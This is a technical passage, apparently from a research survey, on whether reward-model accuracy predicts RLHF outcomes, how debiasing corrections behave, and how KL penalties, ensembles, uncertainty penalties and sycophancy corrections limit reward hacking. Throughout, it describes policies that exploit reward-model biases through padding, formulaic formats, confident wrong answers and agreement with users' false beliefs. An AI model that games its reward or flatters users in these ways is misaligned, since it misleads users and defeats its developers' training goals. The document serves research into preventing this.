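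These numbers are less precise than they look. In a separate test of the KL penalty, Wen and colleagues measured PPO without a penalty again, using the same reward models, and got a Spearman correlation of 0.48 instead of 0.61. They do not explain the difference, which is about as large as the gap between best-of-n and PPO. The correlation rose to 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and was 0.63 with a penalty of 0.10. A moderate penalty may make PPO more predictable, but the evidence is weak.

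Random label noise is also an easy test of whether accuracy predicts optimization results, because it makes some reward models much worse than others. When the researchers instead varied how much of the training data each reward model saw, the correlation under best-of-n was much lower. They suggest that these models were too similar in accuracy to be told apart by it. A reward model and its debiased version are often just as similar in accuracy.

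Lamparth and colleagues report that in another 2024 study, Ivison and colleagues' *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the weakest PPO policy. The margin was narrow and came from single runs, so the result could be due to chance. Both 2024 studies are early evidence. Developers have since built better reward models, and the benchmark has become too easy.

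*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, math, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70 percent of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. In five of the domains, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent instead of 50. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original.

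Scores on the new benchmark correlate strongly with results under best-of-n sampling, but the researchers more cautiously call the benchmark "a helpful signal" for PPO. They also found that PPO results can degrade significantly when the reward model and the policy do not descend from the same base model, so the top-scoring reward model is not always the best choice. Similarly, Raychev and colleagues found that more accurate generative reward models often trained weaker policies.

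Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B tops their table with an average of 84.1 percent. It also scored 84.6 percent on factuality, which tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors. Yet this model, which was used in the GRPO run with the length penalty, scores firm wrong answers above hedged ones. A reward model can therefore lead a demanding benchmark and still have biases that matter under optimization.

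### A case in which accuracy would be enough

Accuracy would predict the damage from optimization if a reward model's only fault were random noise. Wen and colleagues work this out for a proxy score equal to the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. The part of the proxy's gain that is real, and not lucky noise, equals

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

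They plot this share against accuracy numerically, but it also has a closed form. The proxy and gold scores have a correlation ρ, and the share is ρ². Two normal variables with correlation ρ agree on the order of a random pair with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, so

real share of the gain = sin²(π · (accuracy − ½))

The real share of the gains is 35 percent at 70 percent accuracy, 65 percent at 80 percent accuracy, and 90 percent at 90 percent accuracy. In this idealized case, two reward models with equal accuracy would lose the same share of their gains, so a developer would only need to test accuracy.

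The experiments did not fit this curve well, and under best-of-n several pairings fell far from it. When the gold model was the one trained on clean labels, its scores hardly dropped as optimization pressure increased. When the gold model was one trained with 15 percent of labels flipped, its scores fell noticeably under almost every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. The researchers conclude that errors other than independent noise must be involved.

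Spurious features cause systematic errors. A reward model that overrates length does so on every long answer, so a policy can raise its score by writing longer answers. Independent noise gives the policy no such pattern to learn. If two reward models have the same accuracy, but one makes scattered mistakes and the other consistently prefers long answers, a policy could exploit the second far more easily.

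### The gaps between scores

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, not by how much. Halving every score therefore leaves accuracy unchanged but weakens optimization as much as doubling β does.

Changing the gaps between rewards unevenly can matter more than rescaling them all by the same factor. Suppose a policy is equally likely to give any of three answers: a good one worth 1, a plain one worth 0 and a harmful one worth −1. Two reward models both rank the good answer first, the harmful one second and the plain one last, so each gets two of the three comparisons right.

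| | Good answer | Harmful answer | Plain answer | Accuracy | Gold reward after optimization (β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 67% | 0.93 |
| Reward model 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 67% | 0.20 |

Reward models 1 and 2 make the same ranking mistake about the harmful answer. Model 1 makes it by a small margin, and the optimized policy almost always gives the good answer. Model 2 makes it by a wide margin, and the policy gives the harmful answer about 40 percent of the time.

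One part of RewardBench 2 does measure score gaps. For questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", Malik and colleagues check whether every right answer outscores every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. This would catch a reward model that scores "red" far above "green". It would not detect a uniform rescaling, because halving all the scores halves both the gap and the spread.

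When a correction changes the spread of the scores, the spread can grow as well as shrink. Lamparth and colleagues derive an exact expression for the average squared score after a correction. Write gᵢ for the reward model's weight on the corrected feature, gⱼ for its weight on another feature, and Gᵢⱼ for the average product of the two features on the benchmark. Then

new average squared score = old average squared score − gᵢ · (gᵢGᵢᵢ + 2 · sum over other features of Gᵢⱼgⱼ)

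If the features are unrelated, the second term in parentheses is zero and the correction always shrinks the scores. If they are related, the scores can grow. For example, a reward model might give length a weight of 0.5 and two other features weights of 1, with length negatively correlated with both (−0.6 and −0.4). The length term then partly cancels the other two, so removing it raises the average squared score from 1.25 to 2.0 and makes the typical score about 26 percent larger. At the same β, the correction therefore increases the optimization pressure on the policy.

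Removing a bias can also rescale a reward model's scores, and ranking accuracy may change little when this happens. To separate the two effects, Lamparth and colleagues define a version of the correction that also multiplies the new scores by a constant, so that their average square stays the same. Without this step, a change in some other feature of the policy's answers could mean that the policy switched to exploiting that feature or that optimization was stronger. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation during training partly offsets the rescaling, but that standard deviation depends on the policy's current answers, so a constant fitted to benchmark answers doesn't control it.

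### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

In best-of-n sampling, a reward model that orders every pair correctly always picks the best candidate, however small the differences in score. Policy training also needs those differences to be large enough to learn from.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this question using reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn answers. If the reward model gives all the likely answers nearly the same score, training gets almost no signal, even if the model ranks those answers correctly.

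Their first theorem puts a floor under the training time. It concerns gradient flow, an idealized form of policy training with exact gradients and extremely small steps. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

constant × (average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time grows tenfold. This minimum applies whether progress means a higher proxy score or a higher gold reward. The constant in the bound depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and the network. The proof first uses a known result that low variance makes the gradient small. The gradient could still grow quickly during training, so the researchers rule this out by showing that higher-order derivatives are also small.

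The second theorem assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. For any starting policy, optimizing against a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the gold reward arbitrarily more slowly than optimizing against an almost completely inaccurate one.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. A policy gives four answers, each with probability 1/4.

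| Answer | Gold reward | Narrow reward model | Wide reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| D | −0.1 | 0.00 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy | | 100% | 50% |
| Initial growth of gold reward | | 0.0011 | 0.041 |

The narrow model orders every pair correctly. The wide one recognizes that A is best but ranks the other three in reverse. For this kind of policy, the gold reward initially grows at a rate equal to the sum over answers of

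π(y)² · (gold reward − average gold reward) · (score − average score)

The wide model starts out about 39 times faster because nearly all the possible gain comes from moving toward answer A, and it gives a strong signal to do that. Its mistakes about B, C and D matter little because those answers are almost equally bad. The comparison reverses under best-of-n, since the wide model ranks the worst of the remaining answers highest whenever A is missing from the sample.

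Multiplying the narrow model's scores by 35 would mostly fix this in the example. If both sets of scores have the same standard deviation, the wide model's lead shrinks to about 9 percent. The rest remains because part of the narrow model's signal reflects distinctions that barely affect the gold reward.

In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that reward variance and accuracy both affected how fast the reward rose. In some cases, training against a proxy with higher variance even gave a better policy than training against the ground-truth reward. They normalized rewards, so the effect of variance is not just a matter of scale. One possible reason it persists is that normalizing over a broad set of answers does not guarantee a wide spread among the answers that one policy tends to write. They also report that the theory's implications hold for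 practical algorithms, including GRPO.

The spread of rewards depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can separate one language model's answers well and another's hardly at all, so no single accuracy figure could rank reward models for every policy. Differences in spread may be part of the reason RewardBench 2 scores transfer poorly when the reward model and policy come from different model families, but there are other possible explanations.

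Debiasing can reduce reward variance, because removing a feature also removes the score differences it created. A length-corrected reward model may therefore train the policy more slowly, and after a fixed number of steps this could look like either failure or resistance to exploitation. Tracking KL divergence alongside gold reward would help distinguish slow learning from real resistance.

### Answers that the benchmark does not contain

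A fixed benchmark contains only the answers its builders collected. In RewardBench 2, these came from 20 models, and some were written by people. An optimized policy writes different answers, and it moves toward the ones the reward model scores highest, where any overrated answers are concentrated.

Wen and colleagues found that the test pairs that best predict the outcome of optimization depend on the method. They sorted many answers to each prompt by gold score and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. The most predictive pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n, and a high-ranking answer with a middling one for PPO. PPO pushed the policy further, so the reward model's judgment of very good answers mattered more.

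Testing reward models on answers sampled from the policy before optimization did not reliably improve predictions of optimization results. Accuracy on these pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with best-of-n results, compared with 0.75 for accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs. With PPO results, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.61, respectively. This is not very surprising, because optimization favors answers that are not typical of the starting policy, and ordinary accuracy counts every pair equally.

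How well accuracy predicts the results of optimization also depends on the prompts. Accuracy on math prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on math, but only 0.15 with PPO results. Accuracy on safety prompts predicted PPO results on ordinary chat better than accuracy on chat prompts did (0.61 against 0.35). PPO trains one policy on all the prompts together, so what the policy learns from one category can affect its results on another.

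Ranking five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. A few other ranking measures did slightly better still. With a fixed budget for human comparisons, extra answers per prompt helped for best-of-n but gave no significant advantage for PPO.

According to Lamparth and colleagues, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) shows that a bound on a reward model's expected error does not in general guarantee low regret. The average error can be tiny because errors are rare, but optimization can make them common.

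Suppose ordinary answers have a true value of 0 and the reward model scores them 0, but one answer in 10,000 is faulty, with a true value of −1 and a score of 3. The reward model's average error on the reference policy's answers is 0.0004 points. Best-of-64 would choose a faulty answer on about 0.6 percent of prompts. The optimum of KL-regularized training at β = 0.2 multiplies the probability of faulty answers relative to ordinary ones by e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, so 99.7 percent of the policy's answers would be faulty.

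Real training might not get there, because the policy has to produce a faulty answer before training can reinforce it, and a run that samples 20,000 answers would include only about two. Longer runs make this more likely, as does any related behavior that leads toward the faulty answers step by step. The example shows that an average over ordinary answers can give little reassurance, but it does not show that every rare error becomes a disaster.

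### What no score on a fixed test set can certify

Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general limit that applies specifically to debiasing. They fix the original reward model, the correction, the true reward, the list of features, the benchmark answers and β, then construct four reference policies. Because the benchmark doesn't involve the reference policy, every benchmark score is the same in all four cases. But optimizing against the corrected reward model leads to a different outcome in each case: clean success, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection.

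The theorem covers any number that depends only on the original scores, the corrected scores, the features and the true reward for the benchmark's answers. That includes ranking accuracy, win rates, accuracy adjusted for style, calibration, measured reliance on each feature, any combination of these, and formal measures of the distance between two reward functions. Knowing the true reward of every benchmark answer would not help, nor would a bigger or better-labelled test set whose answers have no connection to the policy in question.

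The proof uses three normally distributed features, and the reference policies differ in how these features are correlated in their answers. Correcting for length raises a policy's true reward if its longer answers tend to be worse, and lowers it if they tend to be better.

The theorem shows that the four outcomes can look identical on a benchmark, but not how often this happens with real language models. Its four reference policies are mathematical constructions, and it relies on changing the reference policy, while a developer usually has one policy in mind. Even with the policy fixed, any benchmark that measures only rankings misses changes in the scale of the scores, which can move a correction from one outcome to another.

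The formula for the optimized policy suggests a partial way out for a developer with a fixed policy. If the test answers come from the reference policy and have gold labels, their average gold reward can be reweighted, prompt by prompt:

gold reward after optimization = average of (gold reward × exp(score/β)) / average of exp(score/β)

This estimates the result of ideal KL-regularized training without running it. It works only if the sample contains enough of the answers that optimization will favor. In the example with faulty answers, a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none of them, so the estimate would be badly wrong. Predicting the effect of strong optimization requires answers from an optimized policy.

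Lamparth and colleagues' second theorem compares a policy optimized against the original reward model with one optimized against the corrected model. Under certain conditions, the change in average true reward between the two policies and the change in the average of each untargeted spurious feature are always enough to identify the outcome of the correction. This is close to true by definition, because the outcomes are defined by these same quantities, but the theorem shows which measurements are needed to claim success.

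The conditions are demanding. Both policies must be exact optima at the same β. Rewards and features must be bounded on the reference policy's answers, no feature may duplicate a combination of the others, and each feature must be able to vary while the others stay fixed. Length and the number of exclamation marks don't fully meet this last condition, because a very short answer can't contain many exclamation marks. The evaluator also needs a complete list of spurious features and the true reward, which a real study has to replace with a judge or a factual test.

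The first theorem does not apply to Length-controlled AlpacaEval or Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, because both evaluate a policy's own answers. They can show whether a correction improved the policy, but neither reports the untargeted features, so a higher win rate could still be contaminated success.

### Accuracy before and after a correction

*One Bias After Another* reports RewardBench 2 accuracy of 70.1 percent before its corrections and 69.3 percent after, a drop equivalent to about 15 of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts. This is good evidence that the corrections didn't severely damage the reward models, but it doesn't show whether a policy optimized against the corrected models would be better or worse.

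Comparing results on fixed answers with results under optimization shows how loosely the two have gone together.

| Correction | Change on fixed answers | Change under selection or training |
|---|---|---|
| Activation projection | RewardBench 2 accuracy 70.1% to 69.3% | Best-of-64 win rates from 46.2% to 54.4%, depending on the reward model |
| Activation projection, Allen model | Accuracy on padded math pairs 56.2% to 75.5% | Best-of-64 math accuracy 71.5% to 71.3% |
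| BiasReducer | Accuracy on pairs where style and quality conflict 20.3% to 56.1% | Less verbose and less sycophantic, with comparable quality |
| CausalRM against a standard reward model | Accuracy on math pairs 2.2 and 2.6 points higher | Policy's math accuracy 6.2 and 6.5 points higher after PPO |

The largest gains on fixed answers came from tests built around the targeted bias, which contain far more conflicts between style and quality than a policy's own answers do. CausalRM had a much smaller advantage on fixed pairs but the largest measured gain in policy quality. Four comparisons with different models and measures cannot establish a trend, but they suggest that policy quality does not improve in proportion to accuracy on fixed answers.

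An overall average can also stay steady while the reward model changes a great deal. The stronger version of DIR's length correction raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench slightly more than it lowered accuracy on the easy part, so the average of the two went up by just over one point. A developer who looked only at that average would have missed that the reward model had become much more accurate when style was misleading and much less accurate when style and quality agreed.

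## What limits the exploitation that debiasing leaves?

A debiased reward model still makes errors, because no correction covers every feature. Several methods reduce exploitation of these errors without identifying them in advance. Some keep the policy close to the reference policy, and others lower the reward wherever the reward model seems unreliable. Under most of these methods, however, the policy can still exploit a bias that the reward model applies consistently.

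### What a KL penalty buys

A KL penalty discourages policy changes that improve answers as much as changes that pad them, so it limits exploitation only by limiting all changes to the policy.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that even this limit can fail. The paper treats the reward model's score as the gold reward plus an error, and the result depends on how often the error is extreme. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a threshold shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises. If the scores of the reference policy's answers are heavy-tailed, policies exist that combine an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

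The proof uses a new policy that makes very high scores slightly less rare. For example, suppose the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t³. The new policy raises that probability to 1/t and otherwise behaves like the reference policy.

| Threshold t | Probability, reference policy | Probability, new policy | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
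| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 1.5 | 0.013 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 | 0.00003 | 1,000,000 |

The average score rises by the same amount in both rows, but the KL penalty is nearly zero in the second. If the high scores come from error, the gold reward is no higher than at the start. With normally distributed scores, by contrast, a KL divergence of 0.013 nats can raise the average by at most 0.16 standard deviations.

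Light tails give a better outcome. If the error and the gold reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the gold reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's gold reward grows without bound as the penalty weakens.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Scores on 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. Scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify for Starling. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1 percent of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain about 0.02 points. (The paper's printed figure is 0.026, but the correct result from its numbers is 0.019.) This suggests that today's reward models are light-tailed, although two models are a small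 sample.

However, light tails don't protect against ordinary spurious features, because the guarantee also requires independent errors. A small, steady bonus for length produces no extreme scores, but the policy can still exploit it at a low β.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful, using their own definition of a proxy. Kwa and colleagues describe this work as showing that a KL penalty on individual actions can be ineffective, and as proposing a penalty on changes in how often the policy reaches each state. They reply that KL has the same weakness when applied to states.

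A guarantee becomes possible with a different divergence, and a simple version needs only a correlation. Scale the reward model's score and the gold reward so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the reference policy's answers, and call their correlation ρ. The score then equals ρ times the gold reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an uncorrelated error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average error by more than the square root of its chi-squared divergence, χ², from the reference policy. Therefore

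average gold reward ≥ (average score − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ

With ρ = 0.8, χ² = 1 and an average score of 0.9, the gold reward must rise by at least 0.375. Raising ρ to 0.9 increases this minimum to 0.52, so debiasing strengthens the guarantee if it improves the correlation on the reference policy's answers. The bound also holds when errors depend on length, but it weakens quickly as χ² grows and gives no guarantee for either policy in the table.

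### Ensembles of reward models

Reward models trained on the same data from different random seeds tend to agree on familiar answers and disagree on unusual ones. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) treats that disagreement as a warning that a score may be unreliable. The researchers trained five reward models and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a weight times the variance. The following example uses invented scores and a variance weight of 0.5 to show what each rule can catch.

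| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.5 from every model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Off-topic | 3.0, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.13 |
| Padded | 0.9 from every model | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

One model overrates the off-topic answer so badly that its mean score exceeds the sound answer's. The two conservative rules rank the sound answer above the off-topic one. All five models overrate the padded answer, so it ranks first under every rule.

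The experiment followed the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues, with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In one version, the researchers flipped 25 percent of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. Under best-of-n with 44-million-parameter reward models, both conservative rules avoided overoptimization up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. The final gold reward was up to about 30 percent higher than with a single reward model on clean labels, and up to about 75 percent higher on noisy labels. The plain mean still overoptimized on noisy labels.

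Under PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not end it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 ended it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 for the same protection, which lowered the gold reward significantly. So the ensemble let the policy move further before its gold reward fell.

This design leaves out an important source of shared error. The labels came from the gold model with random flips, so they contained no systematic human bias that would be an error relative to the gold model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, instead used human preferences for dialogue and summarization, and factual-consistency labels for a second summarization task. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times per task,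 which gave 25 reward models per task.

The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 points. But on summaries and dialogue, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different best-of-16 answers more than half the time. Their rankings of the policy's answers diverged further during RLHF on summaries, especially under a weak KL penalty.

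Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs generalized better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and both beat single reward models. Coste and colleagues had varied only the fine-tuning. Pretraining ensembles take much more compute, since every member needs its own pretraining run.

Even in the more diverse ensembles, all members shared some errors. Policies tuned for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, while policies tuned for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Assistants tuned for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Debiasing targets features like length and format, and adding ensemble members trained on the same preferences would probably not remove these errors.

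### Pessimism in best-of-n sampling

A single reward model can also provide a warning signal, with less computation. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers from the policy. The prediction should be accurate for familiar answers and poor for unusual ones. When choosing among answers, the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's score and picks the answer with the highest result. Training the predictor requires prompts but no preference labels.

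The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the reward model came from the OpenAssistant project. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K training questions, then tested best-of-n up to n = 512 on three sets of problems with checkable answers. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
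| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy by 9.6 points at n = 512 and 3.3 points at the peak. The paper's headline gain of 15.5 percent is relative and compares the new method's peak with the old method's final accuracy. Accuracy dipped slightly after its peak, although the paper describes a steady rise.

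In the last row, choosing the most familiar answer without using any reward came within a point or so of the combined method on GSM8K and beat it on the other two sets. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding unfamiliar answers rather than from repairing the reward model. In one example, the reward model ranked a wordy, wrong solution that ignored the required answer format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

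Penalizing unfamiliar answers does little against common biases, though. If the policy often writes long or flattering answers, the predictor learns to reproduce their activations and the penalty stays small. A more powerful predictor also did worse than the lighter versions, with 78.4 to 80.2 percent accuracy at n = 512 against 81.3 to 82.2 percent, apparently because it predicted unusual answers too well. Yu and colleagues tested the method only for selecting answers, not for training a policy. In policy training, the set of answers that count as familiar would have to stay fixed or change with the policy, and both options carry risks.

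### Down-weighting unreliable rewards during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to policy training with SignCert-PO. The method starts from Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so a wrong sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

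The method asks how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip that sign. Write w for the last layer's weights, h for an answer's activations and h̄ for the group's average activations. The advantage is A = w · (h − h̄). Changing w by a vector of length ε can change A by at most ε‖h − h̄‖, so the smallest change that flips the sign is

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose two answers have an advantage of 1, but one lies at distance 2 from the group's average and the other at distance 10, so their Δ values are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.15, the first keeps 70 percent of its advantage, while the second gets a weight of −0.5, so training makes it less likely. The method chooses ε for each batch so that a preset share of answers, between 10 and 50 percent in the experiments, gets a negative weight.

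Ono and colleagues tested the method with eight answers per prompt on Reddit summarization (TL;DR) and on general instructions (AlpacaFarm). A separate gold model compared each policy's answers with reference answers. The table gives win rates at the end of training.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
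|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble of three | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

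BSPO keeps the policy near responses that the reference policy could plausibly produce, and AdvPO lowers rewards using an uncertainty estimate that requires the reward model's training data. SignCert-PO has the highest win rate in five of the six columns, but several margins are small. On AlpacaFarm with Qwen 3B, it leads the starting policy by 2.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.4 across three seeds.

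SignCert-PO's 39-point lead over Dr.GRPO on Pythia 1B comes mostly from avoiding a collapse. Dr.GRPO reached 55.8 percent during training before falling to 21.0, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.0. Perfect early stopping would therefore have closed most of the gap, but a developer without a gold model wouldn't know when to stop. Such a developer also couldn't choose settings by gold win rate on the evaluation prompts, as Ono and colleagues did for every method.

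SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. At a weight of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without the method. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than Dr.GRPO. Its advantage was largest when the reward model was trained on only 116,000 preference pairs and shrank as the number grew, so the method seems to help most when the reward model is weakest.

The ensemble did worse than plain Dr.GRPO in all four summarization columns and better in both AlpacaFarm columns, a much weaker result than Coste and colleagues reported. This may be partly because it had only three members, since Coste and colleagues found a noticeable gap between three and four. The members were also smaller than the single reward model, but full-sized members did not help on Pythia 1B (5.9 percent).

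SignCert-PO can miss a bias that the reward model has learned to reward. Since A = w · (h − h̄), Δ equals the norm of w times the absolute cosine of the angle between w and h − h̄. An answer therefore counts as reliable when it differs from its group mainly along the direction that the reward model rewards. If a length preference contributes heavily to w, an answer that stands out mainly for its length can count as reliable. Ono and colleagues suggest that template-like or verbose answers often have a small Δ and so lose weight. That may be true of extreme cases, but they present it as an interpretation of the theory, not as a measurement of length.

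### The smallest correction for sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, do name a feature, but they set the size of the correction by what optimization would do to it. For a prompt in which the user states a false belief, they divide the reference policy's possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that don't. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers and m₀ the same average over the rest. KL-regularized training makes agreement more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer:

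λ = β · log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

The subtraction multiplies m₁ by exp(−λ/β), which makes it equal to m₀, so agreement stays at the reference policy's rate. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the uncorrected optimum.

For example, suppose the reference policy agrees with a false claim 30 percent of the time. Agreeing answers score 1.0, other answers score 0.8, and β = 0.1. Ordinary training raises agreement to 76 percent, while a penalty of 0.2 on agreeing answers keeps it at 30 percent.

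The right penalty can depend on optimization pressure. Suppose instead that 99 percent of agreeing answers score 0 and 1 percent score 1, while every other answer scores 0.2. Agreeing answers have the lower average, and at β = 0.5 training makes them rarer, so no penalty is needed. At β = 0.1, the rare high scores dominate m₁, and the penalty has to be 0.34. A correction fitted to average scores would miss the need for this penalty.

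Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to measure the reward gap on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 correct answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. As n increased, best-of-n made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

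That experiment supports the account of how sycophancy grows, but the paper does not test the correction itself. It cites Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. Neither result shows how the penalty would affect the gold reward under stronger policy training. The penalty also requires a detector for agreement, and the policy could learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as accepting the user's framing without endorsing the claim.

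Other features may move too. The correction leaves the relative probabilities within each group of answers unchanged, but it shifts probability toward answers that don't agree. If those answers are longer on average than the agreeing ones, length will rise relative to uncorrected training. An exact formula from the same paper can predict such shifts under best-of-n for any measurable feature:

change in the feature's average = n · covariance(feature, qⁿ⁻¹)

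Here q is the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than the given answer, and the covariance is over the reference policy's answers to one prompt. A developer could use the covariance to check emojis or hedges before training, although estimates at large n need many samples.

### Combining them with a debiased reward model

None of the experiments described here applies any of these methods to a debiased reward model. The closest is from Ono and colleagues, who combined SignCert-PO with a technique that periodically retrains the reward model on the policy's current answers. On Pythia 1B, retraining raised Dr.GRPO's win rate from 21.0 to 57.6 percent, but raised SignCert-PO's only from 60.0 to 62.3 percent. The combined runs used a single seed. Retraining keeps the reward model accurate as the policy changes but does not target a spurious feature, so the result is weak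 evidence about debiasing.

There are reasons to expect a debiased reward model to add more. In the ensemble example, removing the length bonus from all five reward models would lower the padded answer's score, which no rule for combining the scores can do. In SignCert-PO, projecting a length direction out of the activations would remove it from both A and ‖h − h̄‖, so length encoded along that direction could no longer make an answer look reliable.

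A KL weight or variance penalty tuned on the original reward model may be too strong or too weak for the debiased one. If developers debias every ensemble member with the same synthetic pairs, any formatting pattern in those pairs could introduce a new error that all the members share.
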